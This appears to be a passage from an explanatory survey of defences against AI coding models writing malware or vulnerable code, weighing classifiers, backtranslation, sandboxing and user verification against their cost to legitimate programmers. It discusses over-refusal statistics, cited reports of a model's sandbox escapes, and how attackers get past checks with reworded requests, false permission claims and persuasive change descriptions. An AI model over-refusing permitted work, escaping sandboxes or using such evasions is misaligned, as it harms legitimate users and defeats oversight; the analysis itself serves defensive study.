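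The first classifier blocked 95% of the malicious requests from the team's own automated attacker. It blocked only 14.5% of prompts from the competition, but most of those were meant to elicit vulnerable code rather than malware, and the system could answer many of them safely. On code from the competition, the second classifier missed 34% of vulnerable samples and flagged 10% of safe ones. The coding model can revise a flagged answer up to twice, but the system returns the last revision without checking it again.

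None of these figures measures how often a malicious request passed both classifiers. Kobza, Černý and colleagues (2026) later tested a smaller AlquistCoder model on separate benchmarks for vulnerable code and malicious assistance, which helps distinguish the two problems.

Even a correct verdict that a request is harmless is a poor reason to relax the code check, because the generated code can still be harmful. In *Scam2Prompt*, Chen, Saba and colleagues (2026) gave models ordinary programming requests based on the content of known scam websites. On average, 4.24% of the programs from four widely used models contained a malicious web address. In 2024, a user lost about $2,500 after running a trading script written by ChatGPT that sent his cryptocurrency wallet's private key to a scam site.

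The researchers then selected 1,377 prompts that had led all four models to include malicious addresses. Seven newer models did so for 12.9% to 47.3% of these prompts. These rates are much higher than a typical programmer would encounter because of how the prompts were selected, but the problem persisted in later models.

General safety filters caught very little of the resulting code. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails blocked none of the prompts and detected at most 0.7% of any model's malicious programs. OpenAI's moderation service flagged none of 3,452 malicious programs, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 8.43%. Since most of the requests contain no sign of harm, even perfect extraction wouldn't have helped these filters.

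About a quarter of the 1,377 prompts name a scam address or domain. For those, an extraction such as "sends data to a trading service" would remove the one detail a safety check could look up.

Chen and colleagues recommend extracting every web address from the finished code and comparing each one with lists of known malicious sites. This check works regardless of the request, but it can't catch sites that aren't yet on the lists. Chen and colleagues found new malicious sites in their study, and the maintainers of a major list confirmed 62 of them.

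### Checks that don't inherit the error

A code check can avoid extraction errors by judging the program without any description of it. Alexopoulos and colleagues tested this with AI reviewers that approve or reject changes to software projects. A simulated attacker, who revised the descriptions in response to rejections, gained approval for 32 of 33 changes that reintroduced known vulnerabilities. Without the description, the reviewers rejected 16 of those 32 changes. They rejected another 12 when the comments and the note attached to the change were also removed. The remaining four had passed even without a persuasive description.

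Telling a model to be sceptical seems less reliable. *ALIBI* (2026), a study of misleading comments, found that removing comments the model couldn't verify worked better than instructing it to distrust them. Liu and Gao presented assurances as claims for the model to verify, which raised accuracy by 18 points in their first set of tests, but the gain didn't recur on new data.

It worked better to check each claim against the code in a separate step, then show the reviewing model which claims were false. On 300 new pairs of functions, this raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when it was given false assurances. For a second model, the gain was about half as large and could have been due to chance. A code check could likewise treat an extraction as a list of claims to test. It would often be unable to verify claims about consent or ownership, and would have to avoid treating them as reassurance.

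Another approach is to infer the request from the answer. *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early version for general harmful requests. (This method is unrelated to the back-translation that Yang and colleagues tested on poisoned models.) The model answers the user's request. A second model receives only the answer and infers what request could have produced it, choosing the most harmful possibility if there are several. The system then gives the inferred request to the first model and, if that model refuses it, refuses the original request too.

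The attacker's wording can influence the guess only through the answer. In tests on GPT-3.5, the defence stopped 88% of attacks in which another model had repeatedly reworded the request. Having GPT-3.5 rate the harmfulness of its own answer, with the attacker's request still in its input, stopped 66%. On Vicuna-13B, the defence stopped 94% of such attacks, but only 56% when the attacker could test each attempt against the defended system. Paraphrasing the request stopped 4% under the same condition.

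These figures come from 50 harmful requests, and a defence counted as successful unless the answer received the highest possible harmfulness score, so the figures may be too favourable. The method roughly doubled the time per answer, although stopping the second answer early removed most of the delay. Wrong guesses caused some needless refusals. Ignoring any guess that would have been unlikely to produce the actual answer reduced these refusals.

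For code, the same method would infer a request from the finished program. An error in the original extraction wouldn't carry over to this inference, especially if the system first removed comments that might repeat a cover story. But the second model could make the same mistake. It might guess that the stolen-folder program from earlier was requested as a backup tool, just as the first extractor did. The method also depends on the coding model refusing the request once it is stated plainly. Wang and colleagues didn't test it on malware.

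Running the program provides evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's description of the program. A sandbox can record which files the program reads, what it deletes and where it sends data, within the limits on network access and running time discussed earlier. The harm tests in VERIHARM-BENCH similarly inspect the files and settings that remain after an agent finishes, without using a model as a judge.

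Each of those tests looks for a harm that its designers had already identified. If a defence used the extraction to choose which harms to test for, any error in the extraction could carry over into the tests. In the example of the colleague's laptop, a defence working from "syncs a folder with a server" might test whether the copies are complete but not whether the program hides itself. Checking every program for the same fixed list of behaviours avoids this problem, but running the script still can't show whether the colleague agreed.

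## What do these defences cost programmers with legitimate requests?

These defences block or weaken legitimate work, mostly for programmers whose work resembles an attack, such as network administrators and security testers. Attacks are probably so rare in ordinary use that nearly every request a sensitive check flags will be harmless. The extra computing time is usually a smaller problem. Some providers now verify users' identities, which helps many security professionals but leaves out other honest users.

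### Honest programs that look like malware

Many of SpecReveal's false positives were dual-use requests for network administration, background processes or persistence settings. A persistence setting makes a program start again whenever the computer restarts. Backup software and trojans both need one to keep working after a restart. A company's monitoring tool may run without a window to avoid interrupting employees, while spyware does so to stay hidden. An administrator looking for weak points in the office network sends much the same traffic as an intruder.

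As with the folder-upload program, the difference is ownership and consent, which the check can usually take into account only if the programmer mentions them in the request.

### Should a check believe a claim of permission?

A security tester might write that a client has given permission to test its servers, but an attacker can write the same thing. The operators of the espionage campaign claimed to be doing defensive testing.

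The case for removing claims of permission is that they stop being useful evidence once attackers copy them. Suppose 60% of honest testers mention permission and only 20% of attackers do. A mention of permission then triples the odds that a request comes from a tester rather than an attacker. But if the check passes more requests that mention permission, attackers will add the claim. Once they make it as often as honest testers do, it no longer helps the check tell the two groups apart, but it may still make the coding model more likely to comply.

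The case for keeping claims of permission is that, without them, the tester's request and the intruder's may be identical. The proof by Yin and colleagues about lost details then applies, so the check has to treat both users alike. These claims also tend to come with limits, such as which servers the client has agreed to include. If an extractor drops those limits, the resulting program may test machines it shouldn't.

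Statements about purpose can also count against the user. An admission is much better evidence than a claim of permission, because someone who writes that the owner doesn't know about the copying has little reason to lie. Anthropic prohibits any request with stated malicious intent, even from security professionals it has verified.

A sensible compromise is for the check to accept an admission of harm as true but label a claim of permission as unconfirmed. The coding model can receive the limits as part of the functional specification. An honest tester with no proof of permission will still get no help if the program would be too dangerous if misused.

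### Most flagged requests are harmless

In SpecReveal's main test, where half of all requests were attacks, 82% of the flagged requests were attacks. This share would be far lower in ordinary use.

Suppose 100 of every 100,000 requests are attacks, a rate chosen only for illustration. The table applies the detection and false-positive rates from the test to the 100 attacks and the 99,900 harmless requests.

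| Rule for flagging a request | Attacks flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Total flagged | Share that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either version looks harmful (98% and 21%) | 98 | 20,979 | 21,077 | 0.46% |
| Both versions look harmful (80% and 9%) | 80 | 8,991 | 9,071 | 0.88% |

About one in 215 requests flagged under the first rule is an attack, compared with one in 113 under the second. But the second rule lets 20 attacks through instead of 2. The first rule flags 666 more harmless requests than the second for each additional attack it catches.

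The false-positive rate in practice would probably be lower, because Chen and colleagues chose harmless requests from the same categories as the malware. But it would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the flagged requests to be attacks. Even a rate of 2.2%, at which DoubtProbe refused ordinary instructions, would produce about 2,200 false alarms.

A flag is therefore weak evidence against the person who triggered it. Anthropic states in its usage policy that a block doesn't by itself indicate a violation. Repeated flags may not be much better evidence, because false positives are concentrated in certain kinds of work. SpecReveal flagged 11 of the 12 harmless requests in its mixed category, so an administrator who writes such programs every day could trigger it nearly every time.

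Companies publish less detail about the systems they run. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the model's safeguards sometimes caught harmless requests and were triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. These safeguards cover more than programming, and the rate could be much higher than average in a few professions.

The rate can also change quickly. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, while Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as the previous model's. If they are, many of the earlier blocks were probably unnecessary.

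### Alternatives to refusal

If a system refused every request flagged under the first rule, it would turn away about 214 legitimate requests for each attack it stopped. That might be acceptable to stop a program that could shut down a hospital, but it is hard to justify for a minor nuisance such as adware.

Human review avoids some of these refusals, but at five minutes each, the 21,077 flagged requests would take about 1,760 hours to review, and the 9,071 flagged under the stricter rule about 760 hours. A provider would have to reserve review for the most dangerous programs. The reviewer would also need evidence that the check lacked, such as a contract with the client, because rereading the same text wouldn't settle a dual-use case.

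A narrower answer inconveniences honest users less than a refusal, because it still gives them something useful. AlquistCoder, for example, answers sensitive requests briefly. Another option is to use a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most Claude applications send requests flagged by the cybersecurity safeguards to an older model, Opus 4.8. A programmer whose legitimate request is flagged may get a worse answer, but that is much less disruptive than a refusal. The protection is also weaker, since simple malware doesn't require the most capable model.

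A provider can also limit what the user receives. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access to a model, because a malicious user can try to steer it. The risk is much lower if the user receives only a specific result, such as a security alert or a patch that fixes a vulnerability. Anthropic's Claude Security tool, for example, scans a customer's code and returns a list of problems with suggested fixes, which a person must approve.

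This suits someone who wants to repair a program, because the patch is all they need. It doesn't help an administrator who needs a script that starts again whenever the computer restarts, because the script itself is dual-use.

### Delay and computing time

Every defence of this kind adds work for the system, but the studies measure it in different ways.

| Defence | Extra work | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
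| SpecReveal | One restatement and two safety judgements | None reported |
| Semantic Consensus Decoding | One extraction, then a second run of the coding model for every token | 50 to 200 milliseconds for extraction; about 1.5 seconds in total to generate 512 tokens |
| DoubtProbe | An extraction, a reconstruction, a comparison and a separate audit | 5% longer than with no defence |

SpecReveal makes three calls, but a system could judge the original request while the auxiliary model writes the restatement, so the user would wait for roughly two. Chen and colleagues note that a developer can choose the auxiliary model and the detector separately, so either could be a cheaper model. However, detection varied so much between judges that the harm from additional missed attacks or false alarms could outweigh the savings from a cheaper detector.

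The overhead of Semantic Consensus Decoding grows with the coding model, because the second run takes more computation on a larger model. Yang and colleagues state that the overhead stays constant because only the small extractor has to process the input, but that is true only of the extraction. They also don't report how long the same model takes without the defence, so readers can't tell from the 1.5 seconds how much delay the defence added.

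DoubtProbe adds little delay because the coding model starts its answer while the checks are running. The system holds the answer back until it has a verdict. Yin and colleagues measured the delay on five harmless and five harmful prompts, three times each, on a server handling one request at a time. The delay could be longer on a busy server, where the extra calls would compete with other users' requests.

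The 5% figure also measures the wait for the complete answer. Many coding assistants show an answer as they write it, and holding it back would make programmers wait longer to start reading, even if the total time barely changed. Running the checks in parallel is also riskier for a code agent, which can change files or contact a server before the verdict arrives. The agent would have to wait for the verdict before acting, or work in a sandbox until it arrives.

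A slower defence isn't necessarily more useful. In the same tests, requests took about 14 times as long with SmoothLLM, which runs several altered copies of each request, as with no defence. SmoothLLM stopped nearly all the attacks but also refused about 96% of the harmless prompts.

A trained classifier can be much faster than a chain of model calls. Ant Group's *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) describes one that checks a request in about 50 milliseconds and covers requests for malicious code, among other threats. It has F1 scores of at least 94% on its main benchmarks, but only in a slower mode in which the model writes out its reasoning. The benchmarks contain nearly as many harmful samples as harmless ones, so, as with SpecReveal, a much larger share of its alarms would be false in ordinary use.

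### Verifying the person instead of the text

Another approach is to find out who the user is before they send a request. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the leading AI companies as converging on this strategy.

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, are the same underlying model. Anyone with a suitable paid plan can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos as available only to vetted users. The same request can therefore get a different answer depending on which version a programmer can use.

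The safeguards seem to limit programmers little outside the restricted subjects. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. Security professionals are affected much more. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work because it is inherently dual-use. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 is better at finding vulnerabilities, which means honest defenders lose more when they are excluded.

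The expanded programme has three levels of access:

| Level | Work it covers | Who can apply | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Defensive work such as incident response and malware analysis | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attack testing and the development of attack tools | Organisations only | Two weeks, but currently longer |
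| Specialized Access | Authorised attack testing of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations only, reviewed with the US government | None |

Verification makes a claim of permission more credible because a tester whose employer and identity are on record can lose access, or face legal action, for lying about a client's consent. An anonymous attacker who loses access can open another account.

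But verification can't show the purpose of each request. An employee may misuse approved access, or someone may steal the account. Anthropic therefore keeps data from most participants to monitor for misuse, requires security measures such as multi-factor authentication, and bans some activities at every level, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks.

In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes having a request blocked in Anthropic's coding tool and getting approval for dual-use work a few days after applying. That wait may be acceptable for a planned project, but not during an attack on the user's own network. Anthropic also warns that approved users may still have permitted work blocked.

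Some honest users can't get the access they need. The programme isn't open to people on the free plan, and an independent tester can't apply for Red Team Access. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs a business registration at least a year old and two certified testers. Anthropic also considers an organisation's legal environment, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These rules may reduce misuse, but they give a private company considerable influence over who can defend their systems with the best tools.

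Verification also wouldn't remove the need for better checks on everyone else. Suppose that, in the earlier example, verified users had made half of the 20,979 harmless requests that the check flagged, and none of the attacks. If the system stopped flagging those users, about 10,500 false alarms would remain, and attacks would still make up less than 1% of flagged requests. Many of the remaining false alarms would probably come from ordinary programmers who occasionally need a background process or a network script and don't consider themselves security professionals.
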